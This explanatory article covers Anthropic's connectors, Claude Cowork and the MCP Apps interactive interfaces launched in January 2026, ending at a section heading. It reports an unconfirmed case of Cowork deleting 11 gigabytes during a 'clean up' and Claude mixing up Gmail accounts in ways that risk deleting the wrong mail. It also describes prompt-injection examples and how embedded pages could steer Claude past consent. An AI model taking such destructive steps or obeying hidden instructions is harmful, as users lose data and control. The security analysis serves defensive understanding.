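# Claude's interactive apps and Anthropic's enterprise push in 2026

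## How Claude was connected to other software before 2026

Anthropic, a San Francisco company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, makes a family of AI models called Claude and a chat product of the same name. On 26 January 2026, it began letting users sign in to their own accounts with work tools and open those tools inside a Claude conversation. The tools included Slack for workplace messaging, Asana for project management, and Figma and Canva for design.

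A Slack or Asana account carries a person's name and usually holds an employer's data. Once Claude can post or edit in such an account, it matters whose permission it is using, who approves each step and who is responsible for mistakes. Anthropic had assembled most of the necessary technology over the fourteen months before it launched Claude's interactive apps, and OpenAI had already put working apps inside its chatbot.

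### Models, tools and permissions

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, using patterns it has learned from a very large body of writing. It can summarize the transcript of a budget meeting, for example, but it can't open a file or send a message on its own. To do those things, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for another program to fetch information or take an action, such as listing the Asana tasks due this Friday. Software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, where the model can use it.

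An agent is an AI system that plans a task and carries it out in several steps, using tools. If a user asks for Monday's status report, an agent might list the open tasks, search Slack to find out why two of them are late, write the report and post it to the team's channel. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one, so the user may not know in advance which tool calls it will make.

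The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI products to outside tools and data. With it, Asana can write one program that lets both Claude and ChatGPT look up a project's deadlines. The tool's maker usually runs this program, called an MCP server, which offers the tool's data and actions to AI products. Asana's server might offer "find a project" and "create a task". The AI product that connects to the server, such as the Claude desktop app, is called the host.

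Anthropic calls a link between Claude and an outside service a connector. For example, a marketing manager who turns on the Canva connector can ask Claude to find last spring's brochure.

The service still has to identify whose brochures to search. Most connectors use OAuth for this, the standard sign-in method that lets a user authorise one service to act in their account on another without handing over a password. An employee who clicks "Connect" for Asana logs in on Asana's own sign-in page and agrees to the access that Claude would get. Asana then issues a token, a revocable string of characters that is included in later requests to authorise them. According to Anthropic's current documentation, an Owner (the administrator of an organisation's Team or Enterprise plan) first adds the connector, and each member then connects with their own account.

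Connecting Claude to other software carries a risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content an AI reads so that it acts against its user's wishes. A supplier's invoice might contain a line in white type telling any AI that reads it to email the client list to an outside address. The model receives both the invoice and the user's request as text, with no hard barrier between them, so it can mistake the hidden line for a request from the user. Connectors increase the danger because they bring in more text written by strangers and give the model more ways to act on it.

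### From MCP to the connectors directory

On 25 November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which two of its engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, had created. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that every new data source required its own custom implementation. If ten AI products each connect to fifty tools, and every pair needs its own link, developers must write 500 links. With a shared standard such as MCP, each product and each tool needs one piece of software, or sixty in all.

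The first version required manual setup, as the software developer Willison (2024) described on the day of its release. Users configured the Claude Desktop app, on a Mac or Windows computer, to run extra programs as servers on the same machine. Each server gave the model lists of tools, resources (content to place in the conversation) and ready-made prompts. The model could then request information or actions from the server, and the app passed messages between them.

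Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Slack, Google Drive, GitHub and a few other systems, so Claude could be connected to Slack from MCP's first day, though few office workers would have set this up. The early adopters Anthropic named were the payments company Block, a firm called Apollo and four makers of programming tools. Servers that could run remotely and serve a whole organisation came later.

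Claude Code, an agent for programmers, came next and mattered more to Anthropic's income. A developer describes a bug or a feature, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and returns the changes for review. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, dates the first launch to February 2025, while Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* dates the public launch to the middle of the year. The dates differ because Anthropic began with a limited preview. According to Futurum, Claude Code's revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion within six months of its public launch.

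A revision of MCP in March 2025 added sign-in through OAuth, and in May Anthropic let Claude connect to servers that tool makers hosted online. Asana's was among the first. A subscriber could sign in to Asana and then ask Claude about a project or have it create a task, without installing anything. A hosted Slack connector followed in October.

On 14 July 2025, Anthropic opened a directory where users could browse such links and switch them on with a click. Anthropic's *Discover tools that work with Claude* (2025) featured Notion, Canva and Stripe as remote services, which Claude reached over the internet, and Figma, Socket and Prisma as applications on the user's own computer. Anthropic's *Browsing and Connecting to Tools from the Directory*, a help page from that summer, states that web connectors were only for paying subscribers, while desktop extensions were open to all users, including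 those on the free plan. It also told users that the tools could access their data and "take actions on your behalf". The question of Claude's authority in a work account therefore predates the interactive apps of 2026, because users had been giving Claude that authority since at least the summer of 2025.

These connectors returned text. If a manager asked Claude about the state of a product launch in Asana, the server returned task names, owners and dates, and Claude turned them into a paragraph or a list. To move a deadline, the manager could describe the change and trust Claude to pass it on correctly, or open Asana in another tab and drag the task. This is a small nuisance for a list of dates, but a description in words is close to useless for a slide or page layout, which the user needs to see to judge.

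### Apps inside ChatGPT, and MCP-UI

OpenAI dealt with that problem first. At its developer conference on 6 October 2025, it announced apps that run inside ChatGPT and a toolkit for building them, the Apps SDK. The toolkit extended MCP, the standard created by its rival Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025), the apps answer requests in ordinary language and "include interactive interfaces you can use right in the chat".

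SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT apps, embedded Codex coding agent at DevDay* (2025) listed the first seven ChatGPT apps as Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Expedia, Figma, Spotify and Zillow. A user could name an app in a prompt, or describe a task and let ChatGPT suggest one. VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces Apps SDK* described a demonstration with Coursera, which sells online courses. After the login, a lecture video appeared in the conversation. It stayed pinned to the top of the screen while the presenter kept typing, and users could ask ChatGPT about what the video was showing. An app could also fill the whole screen.

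Most of that list serves people planning a trip, looking for a home or choosing music. Only Canva and Figma are widely used at work. OpenAI also left out its business customers at first, adding ChatGPT's Business, Enterprise and Edu plans in preview on 13 November. On 17 December it began accepting apps from any developer for review and opened an app directory. The sample tasks in OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* were ordering groceries, turning an outline into a slide deck and searching for an apartment. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025), the first approved apps would arrive gradually in the new year, and developers selling physical goods could at first only send buyers to a website or another app to pay. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT had very few apps that an office would need.

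Outside the big companies, two developers, Ido Salomon and Liad Yosef, had been working on the same problem since the spring of 2025. Their open-source project, MCP-UI, let an MCP server send back a small piece of web page in addition to text. The host displayed it in a sandboxed frame, which kept the page's code separate from the rest of the application. When the user pressed a button in the frame, the frame sent a message to the host, which could turn it into a tool call. The online-shop company Shopify used this for product cards, so that shoppers could click to pick a size and colour instead of typing. MCP-UI worked only in hosts that supported it, and Claude did not. In November 2025, Salomon and Yosef joined people from Anthropic and OpenAI in proposing a common extension to MCP, called MCP Apps, which the January launch would use.

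Microsoft could put its Copilot assistant into Word, Excel and Teams, and Google could put Gemini into Gmail and Docs, because they own those products. Anthropic had no word processor or mail service, so for people to do office work in Claude, other companies' tools would have to be available inside it.

### Anthropic's dependence on business customers

Anthropic earned most of its revenue from businesses. The Star's *Exclusive-Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say* (2025), a Reuters story from October, put the share at about 80%. In September 2025, when it raised $13 billion from investors, Anthropic (2025) reported more than 300,000 business customers. The number of customers worth over $100,000 a year each had grown nearly sevenfold in twelve months. The Reuters story gave OpenAI's revenue as $13 billion a year in August and attributed its growth to the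 continued rise of ChatGPT, while Anthropic had no consumer product on that scale.

In 2025 Anthropic often published its "run-rate revenue", a projection of annual revenue that is typically the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve (Willison, 2026). This rose from about $1 billion at the start of the year to over $5 billion in August, according to the company's September announcement. Anthropic later reported about $9 billion for the end of the year.

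Anthropic’s revenue for 2025 was about half its December run rate of $9 billion. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reported $4.6 billion for the year, from a draft share-sale document that Reuters had reviewed. The two figures differ because much of the revenue came late in the year. Revenue for the first half was $1.2 billion, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), an article on the first version of the document that Anthropic filed publicly, in October 2026. Sacra, working from that filing and an amendment of 2 November, gives $2.545 billion for the first nine months and $4.585 billion for the year. That leaves about $2 billion for the last quarter, or a little over $8 billion annualised, which is consistent with a run rate of $9 billion in a fast-growing December.

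All these totals are generous in one respect. Many customers buy Claude through Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud service, and Futurum Group points out that Anthropic counts everything they pay for Claude as revenue, including the cloud company's share.

Despite its fast growth, Anthropic was in an insecure position. Two customers, whom press reports did not name, supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, and Anthropic warned investors that many of its largest customers had no long-term contracts and could cut their spending. Its costs also far exceeded its income. Nolan reports that it spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, well above the year's whole revenue, and had an operating loss of $8.06 billion. Anthropic needed more business customers, and more kinds of work that each would pay for. Programmers were already spending heavily on Claude Code, whose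 run rate The Star put at nearly $1 billion in October, but they are a small part of most companies' staff.

### What office workers still lacked

Little in Claude Code's method is specific to programming. An agent that can read a folder of source files, change some of them and check the result can do much the same with a folder of receipts or interview notes. But Claude Code's presentation was an obstacle for people in other jobs, such as accountants and recruiters. It ran mainly in a terminal, the plain text window in which programmers type commands, and its name and marketing suggested that it was only for programmers. To address this, Anthropic built Claude Cowork, an agent for non-coding work based on Claude Code, and released it on 12 January 2026.

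The connectors had the opposite problem, because anyone could switch one on but could only use it to have a conversation about their work. Digital Citizen's *What Are Claude Connectors*, a guide for general readers, describes using the older connectors as "exchanging text about a tool" rather than using a live version of the tool inside Claude. Users could not edit a draft, chart or task board in the chat, or review it there before Claude changed it. Anthropic addressed that limit with the interactive apps, which it released two weeks after Cowork.

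## Claude Cowork, 12 to 25 January 2026

### Why and how Anthropic built it

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), says the company built Cowork because people kept using Claude Code for work unrelated to code. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, listed some of these uses in a post that appears in VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files*: researching holidays, building slide decks, cancelling subscriptions, recovering wedding photos from a hard drive and controlling an oven. Felix Rieseberg, who helped build Cowork, said in a March interview, Latent Space's *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*, that the trend grew in December 2025. Some of the new users had no technical background and were using Claude Code to manage their expenses.

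According to Rieseberg, Anthropic's staff had been making prototypes for at least a year and a half. All were meant to get people who were used to asking a chatbot questions to hand over whole tasks instead. Cowork combined the best pieces of those prototypes.

The team put the release together in about a week and a half. Cherny said that Claude Code wrote "all" of it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* (2026), while the team mostly made product and architecture decisions. That build time covers only the last stage of the work, though it was good publicity for Claude Code. Rieseberg has pointed out that the prototypes already existed and that the agent inside Cowork is Claude Code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* concludes that he was probably counting mainly the work on the interface.

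One important addition was a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. In January, Cowork ran it on the user's Mac, and Claude worked inside it. This kept Claude out of folders the user had not chosen and let it install the programming tools it needed without asking. Rieseberg gave the example of a lawyer who has no good way to decide whether Claude may install Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other programs.

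Anthropic also tuned Cowork for office work. It tests Cowork on tasks like those of a finance department or a legal office. Because people give Cowork longer and vaguer jobs than they give Claude Code, Anthropic uses standing instructions to tell the model to plan and to question the user often. Otherwise the two products differed little. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) described Cowork as Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and the protective barrier already set up.

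### One task from start to finish

In one of Anthropic's launch examples, Claude turned a pile of receipt screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. The user opened the Cowork tab in the Claude desktop app, chose the folder of images and described the result they wanted, perhaps a table with the date, seller, amount and category of each purchase. The app then made that folder available inside the virtual machine.

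Claude often began with questions, such as whether to convert foreign currencies. On 13 January, Wolpers gave it a messy folder of 142 prompt files for a course he teaches (Wolpers, 2026, *Claude Cowork*). Claude read the course outline and asked him three questions, including whether he wanted new folders, an index or both. It then proposed a plan and waited for his approval.

To turn a folder of files into a spreadsheet, Claude has to write a short program for part of the job, run it, check the output and move on to the next part. *What Claude Cowork Actually Does* (Toback, 2026) describes a February test with purchasing-card receipts. The program hit an error, and Claude found the cause, fixed it and delivered the finished files while Toback waited. With a large folder, Claude could also split the work and run several parts in parallel. A side panel showed which steps were complete and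 which files were in use, and the user could type a correction while Claude worked.

Anthropic promised that Claude would ask "before taking any significant actions", but did not define "significant". Deleting duplicate receipts from a folder changes the user's existing files in a way that adding a spreadsheet does not. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* says Claude now may not permanently delete a file until the user clicks "Allow". DZone's *Working With Cowork* (2026) says Anthropic added that prompt after the launch. It also includes an unconfirmed account of a user who asked Cowork to "clean up" a folder on the first day and lost 11 gigabytes of files.

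The finished spreadsheet was an ordinary file that the user could open in Excel. Early results were mostly good. Tech Brew's *Thanks to Claude Cowork, I'm finally at inbox zero* (2026) reported that Claude was slow but accurate when it searched a month of email for receipts, downloaded them and added up the spending. Wolpers got back an index and ten tidy folders containing 128 prompts. He did not say what had happened to the other fourteen files, but Claude had left the originals in place so that he could check.

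That kind of checking can cancel out the time saved. Anthropic told Axios that it had designed Cowork to avoid "workslop", meaning AI output so full of mistakes that fixing it takes longer than doing the job by hand (*Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks*, 2026). It argued that software engineers rely on the same architecture for production work, and would not if the results needed constant cleaning up. This argument is only partly convincing, because programmers can run automatic tests on code, while an office manager has no comparable way to catch Claude reading €18 as €78.

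### How it differed from a chat

Toback thought that Claude in a browser would have written him nearly the same script, but he would have had to run it himself, which means opening a terminal, installing whatever the script needs and dealing with the errors. Cowork did all of that for him. He was glad to be rid of these chores despite his years of experience with them, and a script alone is of little use to someone who has never opened a terminal.

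The user also had less chance to catch a mistake early. In an ordinary chat, people read each answer before asking for the next, so a misunderstanding usually wastes only one reply. In Cowork, Claude might misread an instruction at the start and apply it to hundreds of files before anyone looked. The questions and the plan are meant to prevent this. Rieseberg told Latent Space that Claude should not go off for four hours and come back with the wrong thing.

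Anthropic compared using Cowork to "leaving messages for a coworker". Users could queue several tasks, and Claude would work on them in parallel. In a live review on the podcast AI & I, the hosts had Claude audit a calendar, and the job ran for an hour.

Cowork could reach beyond the chosen folder. It could use connectors the user had already set up, such as Asana or Notion. With Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, it could also open websites, click buttons and fill in forms. Rieseberg said many people give up on connectors because they don't want to authorise 25 of them one by one and then find that half can't do what they need. With the browser, Claude can use the same pages as the user.

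Claude also made mistakes in the browser. Tech Brew's reviewer had over 10,000 messages in Gmail and gave Claude detailed rules for what to delete, which cut the storage in use from 64% to 31% in an hour or two. But Claude sometimes confused one Google account with another, even when the right one was open in a tab, which could lead it to delete mail from the wrong account.

### Release dates and early limits

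Anthropic released Cowork in stages, starting with its most expensive individual plan.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Max subscribers ($100 or $200 a month) | Mac |
| 16 January | Pro subscribers ($20 a month) | Mac |
| 23 January | Team and Enterprise plans | Mac |
| 10 February | All paid plans | Windows |

The most important date for employers was 23 January. According to Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, Cowork was on by default. Unless an Owner turned it off, an organisation's staff had an agent available from that day, three days before the interactive apps arrived.

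Anthropic called Cowork a "research preview" until 9 April, when, according to its *Release notes*, it made Cowork generally available. Cherny described the first version as "early and raw". It worked only in the desktop app, and tasks did not carry over between computers. Dan Shipper, who runs the subscription service Every, complained to Axios that he could work in only one folder at a time.

Cowork was also unreliable. Wolpers ran into an error because Anthropic's servers were overloaded, though Claude later picked up where it had stopped. When Toback lost his internet connection for a couple of minutes, Cowork froze. Restarting the app and the Mac did not help, so he had to clear the app's stored data. He blamed the split between the virtual machine, which ran on his computer, and the model, which ran on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic has since moved the whole process to its servers.

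Cowork's performance varied considerably by task. Willison asked it which of his unpublished blog drafts were closest to ready. It found 46 recent drafts, searched his site 44 times to check which he had already published, and gave him a useful shortlist of three, although one had already appeared elsewhere. Tech Brew's reviewer could not get it to summarise a PDF from that morning's downloads. The reviewer also found the permission requests at nearly every step tiresome, though understandable for security.

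### Anthropic's warnings and Willison's objection

In the launch announcement, Anthropic warned that Claude could do destructive things, such as deleting files, if a user told it to. Claude might also misinterpret instructions, so Anthropic advised users to give "very clear guidance" about such actions. Attackers could also use prompt injection to change Claude's plans. Anthropic said it had built sophisticated defences, but that making agents safe was still "an active area of development in the industry".

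Anthropic's help page *Using Cowork safely* gave more detailed advice. It recommended a separate working folder, backups of important files and a browser limited to trusted sites. It also told users to avoid giving Claude access to sensitive files "like financial documents", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own example of a folder of receipts. By 10 February the page stated that users "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude" on their behalf, including messages it sends, purchases it makes and data it changes.

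Willison objected to another piece of advice on that page, which told users to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". He did not think it fair to ask this of non-programmers. If one of the receipts carried hidden instructions, the user would see, at most, one more command in a long series, and would have to know what it does to realise that anything was wrong. Anthropic partly conceded this on the same page, saying that users shouldn't expect to check every command and should look out for broader signs, such as Claude opening files or websites they had never mentioned.

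He explained the technical side of his worry in *Cowork*, a thread that adocomplete started on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The virtual machine protects files outside the chosen folder, but hidden instructions could still get Claude to steal the files inside that folder. He thought the best remedy was to remove the agent's ability to send data out. He admitted that this would make the agent much less useful and wouldn't stop every attack. For example, an attacker could still have Claude understate Germany's sales figures by 10% whenever someone asks for them.

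Replying in the same thread, Rieseberg stressed that Cowork ran in a full virtual machine that contained only the folders the user had selected. He wrote that there was "much more to do" and that Anthropic was investing in it. The company also trained Claude to refuse malicious instructions, scanned incoming content for them, and by default restricted which internet addresses Claude could reach. Cherny said that Claude worked from summaries of web pages partly because a summary is less likely to pass on a hidden instruction. Anthropic acknowledged on its help page that the chance of a successful attack was "still non-zero". Willison gave the company credit for being honest about this, but argued that no filter can be guaranteed to stop the next attack.

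Two months later, Rieseberg came close to agreeing with Willison about users. He told Latent Space that asking people to approve each script doesn't work, because they either can't judge whether it is safe or won't read it. He concluded that Anthropic should make Claude safe enough to leave alone, by layering several imperfect defences so that one catches what another misses. If he is right, advising users to watch for suspicious actions adds little protection, and they depend almost entirely on the quality of Anthropic's defences.

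The virtual machine, the defence that Rieseberg emphasised most at launch, does little to protect a user's online accounts. Anthropic says in its current guide that isolation protects the computer but does not change what Claude can do "through the access you've granted". If a user has connected Slack and Claude posts a message there, the virtual machine does not stop it from reaching the user's colleagues.

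## Interactive apps, 26 January 2026: what was launched and how it works

On 26 January 2026, Anthropic added interactive interfaces to nine of Claude's connectors. For example, a user who asked Claude to tell the team about a new meeting time could now preview and edit the formatted Slack message in the conversation, then send it.

### The nine apps

All nine apps came from other companies. They were for use at work, unlike most of ChatGPT's first apps. Anthropic's *Your favorite work tools are now interactive connectors inside Claude* (2026), the launch announcement, describes each in one line.

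| App | Purpose | What the user could see | What the user could make or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Product analytics | Charts and trends | The settings of a chart |
| Asana | Project management | Projects, tasks and timelines | New projects and tasks, which the team then sees in Asana |
| Box | File storage | Search results and document previews | No changes listed, though the user could ask Claude about a file |
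| Canva | Design | Presentations | Outlines, branding and design |
| Clay | Sales research | Companies and contacts, with phone numbers, company size and funding | Drafts of sales messages |
| Figma | Design | Flow charts, Gantt charts (project timelines) and other diagrams | New diagrams in FigJam, Figma's whiteboard |
| Hex | Data analysis | Charts and tables, with citations | The way a chart shows the data |
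| monday.com | Project management | Boards and progress | Boards and task assignments |
| Slack | Messaging | Past conversations and message drafts | The wording and format of a message before posting it |

Who approves a change matters most in Slack, Asana and monday.com, because a misassigned task or a message in the wrong channel reaches colleagues straight away. A badly chosen setting in an Amplitude chart misleads the person viewing it. Of the three apps where approval matters most, Anthropic mentioned a review step only for Slack in its announcement.

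Some reports counted ten apps. IBTimes UK's *Claude's MCP Apps Update Reveals Live Slack, Figma and Canva* (2026), for example, gives the number as ten but lists only nine. The tenth was probably Salesforce, the business software company that owns Slack. Anthropic put it at the end of the list under "Coming soon", where it still was in November 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Asana, Figma, Slack, and more tools directly into Claude*, Salesforce planned to add its Agentforce, Data 360 and Customer 360 apps later.

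### Launch terms and later changes

Anthropic has since edited the announcement, which still carries its original date but now includes terms that did not apply in January. The Decoder and TechInformed reported at the time that the apps were available on the web and desktop for the Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans, and that Cowork would get them later. Sean Strong, Anthropic's product manager for MCP Apps, said in an interview quoted by IBTimes UK that connectors cost nothing on top of the subscription.

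| | 26 January 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Pro, Max, Team, Enterprise | Free, Pro, Max, Ultra, Team, Enterprise |
| Devices | Web and desktop | Web, desktop, iOS and Android |
| Claude Cowork | "Coming soon" | Available |
| Anthropic's name for them | Interactive apps | Interactive connectors |

Anthropic opened connectors to free users on 11 February, announcing the change in a post that Product Compass reproduces. The interactive apps reached phones on 25 March, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026). By June, Anthropic had updated the announcement to include free plans, phones and Cowork.

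At first, then, Anthropic's two January products did not fully work together. Cowork could use Asana's connector but could not show the Asana board.

### The standard behind the apps

Each tool's server supplies its own interface, and Claude displays it through MCP Apps, an extension to the Model Context Protocol. This meant Anthropic did not have to build nine separate displays.

On launch day, the standard's maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol blog that a user looking at hundreds of database rows can sort them by revenue with a click, instead of typing another request and waiting.

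The maintainers had proposed the extension as SEP-1865 (SEP stands for "Specification Enhancement Proposal") on 21 November 2025, in an earlier post on the same blog, Model Context Protocol (2025). Nine people wrote the proposal: Ido Salomon and Liad Yosef, who had made MCP-UI; Olivier Chafik, Jerome Swannack and Anton Pidkuiko, who worked at Anthropic; Nick Cooper, Bryan Ashley and Alexi Christakis, who worked at OpenAI; and Jonathan Hefner.

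*SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) explained why rivals should agree on a standard. MCP-UI and OpenAI's toolkit solved the same problem in incompatible ways, so a company like Asana would have had to write and maintain one interface for ChatGPT and another for everything else. Each host might also have had its own security rules.

Competition seems to have helped the proposal. AAIF's *MCP Apps* (2026), a report by the Agentic AI Foundation on a keynote that Salomon and Yosef gave in April, recounts that MCP-UI had struggled to win support at an early summit. Four days later OpenAI released its toolkit, and the most widely used chatbot now supported the idea. The specification became stable on 26 January, the day Anthropic launched the apps.

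Two design choices in MCP Apps affect security. First, a server must register its pages in advance, whereas in MCP-UI it could send a new piece of web page with every answer. Registration is less convenient for developers but lets the host inspect a page before showing it. Second, MCP Apps left out external websites for the time being. Tool makers could easily have offered these by showing their existing web apps, but the model would have had trouble seeing what was on the page, and the host would have had trouble reviewing it. Anthropic returned to that idea in its November 2026 upgrade.

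### What a server has to supply

A server needs a page and a tool that points to it. The page is ordinary HTML, the language of websites, together with the code that makes its buttons work. Its address begins with `ui://`, which marks it as an MCP interface. The tool's definition contains that address. Here is an invented example for a project board, simpler than anything Asana would use:

```
{
  name: "show_board",
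  // the model reads this line to decide when to use the tool
  description: "Show a project's tasks as a board",
  // what the model has to fill in: the project's name
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { project: { type: "string" } }
  },
  _meta: {
    ui: {
      // the page that the host should display
      resourceUri: "ui://boards/project",
      // who may call this tool
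      visibility: ["model", "app"]
    }
  }
}
```

Without the `_meta` block, this would be a normal MCP tool that returns text. A host that can't show interfaces ignores the block, so the tool still works there.

The `visibility` line sets whether the language model ("model"), the page ("app"), or both can call the tool. If the developer leaves the line out, both can. The host hides tools marked only "app" from the model, which doesn't need them. A "refresh" button might use such a tool. If a tool is marked only "model", the host must refuse any call to it from the page. The "app" mark covers only pages from the same server, so Asana's board cannot call Slack's tools directly.

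### A project board, message by message

When a manager who has connected Asana wants to see the board for a website relaunch, the model, the host (here the Claude app), Asana's server and the page that shows the board all take part. The page exchanges messages with the host because it can't contact the server directly. These messages are in JSON-RPC, a text format in which one program names an action for another to perform, adds the details and gets a numbered reply.

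1. When the host connects to the server, it asks for the list of tools (`tools/list`) and finds the pointer to the board's page. It can fetch that page at once (`resources/read`), before anyone needs it.
2. The manager types the request. The model chooses `show_board` and fills in "Website relaunch", and the host sends the tool call (`tools/call`) to the server.
3. The server returns the result in two forms. A short text for the model might read "14 tasks, 3 overdue". The page gets the complete data, with every task's number, owner and date, which the host keeps out of the model's context (the text the model works from).
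4. Meanwhile, the host loads the page into a frame in the conversation. The page announces itself (`ui/initialize`), and the host replies with practical details such as the size of the frame, the language, the time zone and whether the user prefers dark colours. The page then confirms that it is ready.
5. The host passes on the project's name (`ui/notifications/tool-input`) and the complete data (`ui/notifications/tool-result`), and the page draws the board.
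6. The manager ticks "Approve homepage text". The page sends the host a tool call for a second tool, `complete_task`.
7. The host checks that pages may call this tool, asks for approval if it is set up to do so, and forwards the call to the server. The server marks the task as done in Asana. Its reply goes back through the host to the page, which moves the card.
8. The page sends a note for the model (`ui/update-model-context`), such as "The user completed 'Approve homepage text'. 13 tasks remain." The host holds on to it and normally gives it to the model with the manager's next message.

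The message in step 6 would look like this:

```
{
  jsonrpc: "2.0",
  id: 7,                          // the reply will carry the same number
  method: "tools/call",
  params: {
    name: "complete_task",
    arguments: { task: "1182" }   // the task the manager ticked
  }
}
```

The model is not involved in steps 6 and 7. In the specification Salomon and Yosef wrote, the host forwards the call straight to the server, and the model receives no information about it unless the page sends a note. AAIF's report, however, quotes them as saying that the host routes a click "back through the model".

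Step 8 is therefore important but optional. Each note also overwrites the one before. If the manager ticks two tasks before typing again and the page reports only the latest tick, Claude will learn about only the second. Developers can avoid this by making each note describe the whole board. Otherwise, Claude could remind the manager to finish a task that the board already shows as done.

In this example, the model chose the tool in step 2, and the manager completed the task in step 6. If the manager had typed "mark the homepage text as approved" instead, the model would have called `complete_task`, and the server would have received the same kind of request. Nothing in the standard call shows Asana whether a person or the model decided to make it. A developer who wants to distinguish the two can give the page its own tool that the model can't call. Either way, Claude works with the access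 the manager granted when connecting Asana because, according to Anthropic's *Use interactive connectors in Claude*, interactive apps use "the same permissions" as the connector.

### The four safeguards

An interactive app is code from another company running inside Claude. Salomon and colleagues considered how an attacker could exploit this. For instance, a server could supply a harmful page, or a page could try to break out of its frame, make tool calls the user never wanted, steal data or trick the user into giving up a password. The standard's maintainers list four protections: sandboxing, pages the server declares in advance, messages the host can log, and consent for tool calls from the page.

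#### Sandboxing

Claude shows the page in a sandboxed frame, like the one MCP-UI used. In a browser, the host must use two frames, one inside the other, and load the outer one from a different web address than the host's. Browsers don't let code from one address read data that belongs to another, so the page can't read the surrounding conversation or copy the cookies that keep the user logged in. The page also can't contact any outside address that its server hasn't declared. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview*, if the server declares none, the page can't make any outside connections. Using the camera, microphone, location or clipboard requires a separate request, which the host can refuse.

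This is the strongest of the four safeguards, because the browser enforces it and nobody has to notice an attack for it to work. But the server's developer writes the list of permitted addresses, so a dishonest developer can add their own. The server also has access to everything the user does through its tools. Sandboxing therefore protects Claude and the user's other accounts from a bad app much better than it protects the data the user gives to that app.

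It also can't stop a page from deceiving users, for example by imitating a login form to collect a password. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge this and advise hosts to mark the edges of the frame clearly. But their specification also lets a page request no visible border, so it is up to each host to refuse when a border would help.

#### Pages declared in advance

Because the page can be fetched before it runs, the host can search the code for suspicious patterns and block pages it has identified as harmful. The host can also compute a hash, a kind of fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the page. Anthropic says apps in its directory must meet additional design, security and testing requirements.

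A review of this kind can miss what a page loads later. The page may load code from outside addresses that its server has declared, and that code can change after the review. The host also reviews the template while it is empty. On a task board, for example, the task names arrive later with the data, and anyone who can add a task to the project can write them.

#### Messages that the host can log

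Every message from the page has a fixed format, so the host can keep a readable record. If a task disappears from the board, an investigator could see that the page called a certain tool with a certain task number. The record helps only after a mistake, and only if the host keeps it and the right people can see it. TechInformed pointed out at launch that, by Anthropic's own account, Cowork activity did not appear in the audit logs or data exports that companies use for oversight, and that Anthropic told customers not to use Cowork for regulated work. The apps were not yet in Cowork, so this gap did not affect them on the first day, but it meant an employer could not assume that a message that could be logged would appear in the company's log.

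#### Consent for calls from the page

A host can ask for the user's approval before it forwards a tool call from the page. The page's code can make a call without any click, and the message looks the same as one sent when the manager ticks a task. The prompt gives the user a chance to stop a call they didn't start.

Salomon and colleagues let the host decide whether to ask the user for approval. The maintainers used firmer language when they published a draft of the next MCP version in May 2026, saying that every action that starts in the interface takes "the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This rule is only as strict as the host's rules for direct calls. If a user has told Claude to complete Asana tasks without asking, the user won't be asked when that action starts in the interface either.

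A page can also affect Claude without calling a tool, by adding a message to the conversation in the user's role (`ui/message`). The host may ask for consent but doesn't have to. The maintainers present this as an advantage. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps* describes an app that asks for a meeting to be scheduled and leaves the host to arrange it through the user's other connected tools, "subject to user consent". This partly gets around the rule that keeps a page to its own server. Asana's board can't call Slack's tools, but it can add a message that leads Claude to call them, so the user's protection depends on how carefully the host asks for consent.

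#### What the safeguards leave to the user

All four safeguards limit what the embedded page can do, but they don't prevent Claude from proposing a bad action. Suppose Claude misreads a discussion and drafts a Slack message telling 200 colleagues that the new website goes live on the 3rd, when the team had agreed on the 13th. Slack's page stays inside its frame, matches the version the host reviewed and sends a message the host can log. Claude may also ask for approval. None of these steps checks the date against the discussion, so only a person who knows the right date is likely to catch the mistake.

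The interface helps the person checking Claude's work, because a formatted draft is easier to check than a description of one. It helps less as the amount of work to check grows. If Claude turns a long conversation into forty Asana tasks, each with an owner and a deadline, the manager still has to read all forty, even if the board displays them neatly.

Anthropic also set its own limits. Apps in the conversation can't make purchases, and owners of Team and Enterprise plans can switch off the tool calls that display an interface while leaving the connector's text functions on. This removes the risks of embedded code but also the previews, and Claude can still make changes through the text tools. Anthropic says on its help page that a third-party app's developer "is responsible for the content shown". This makes Hex's developer responsible for a misleading chart in the app, but it doesn't cover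 Claude's decision to act on that chart.

### Which other products adopted MCP Apps

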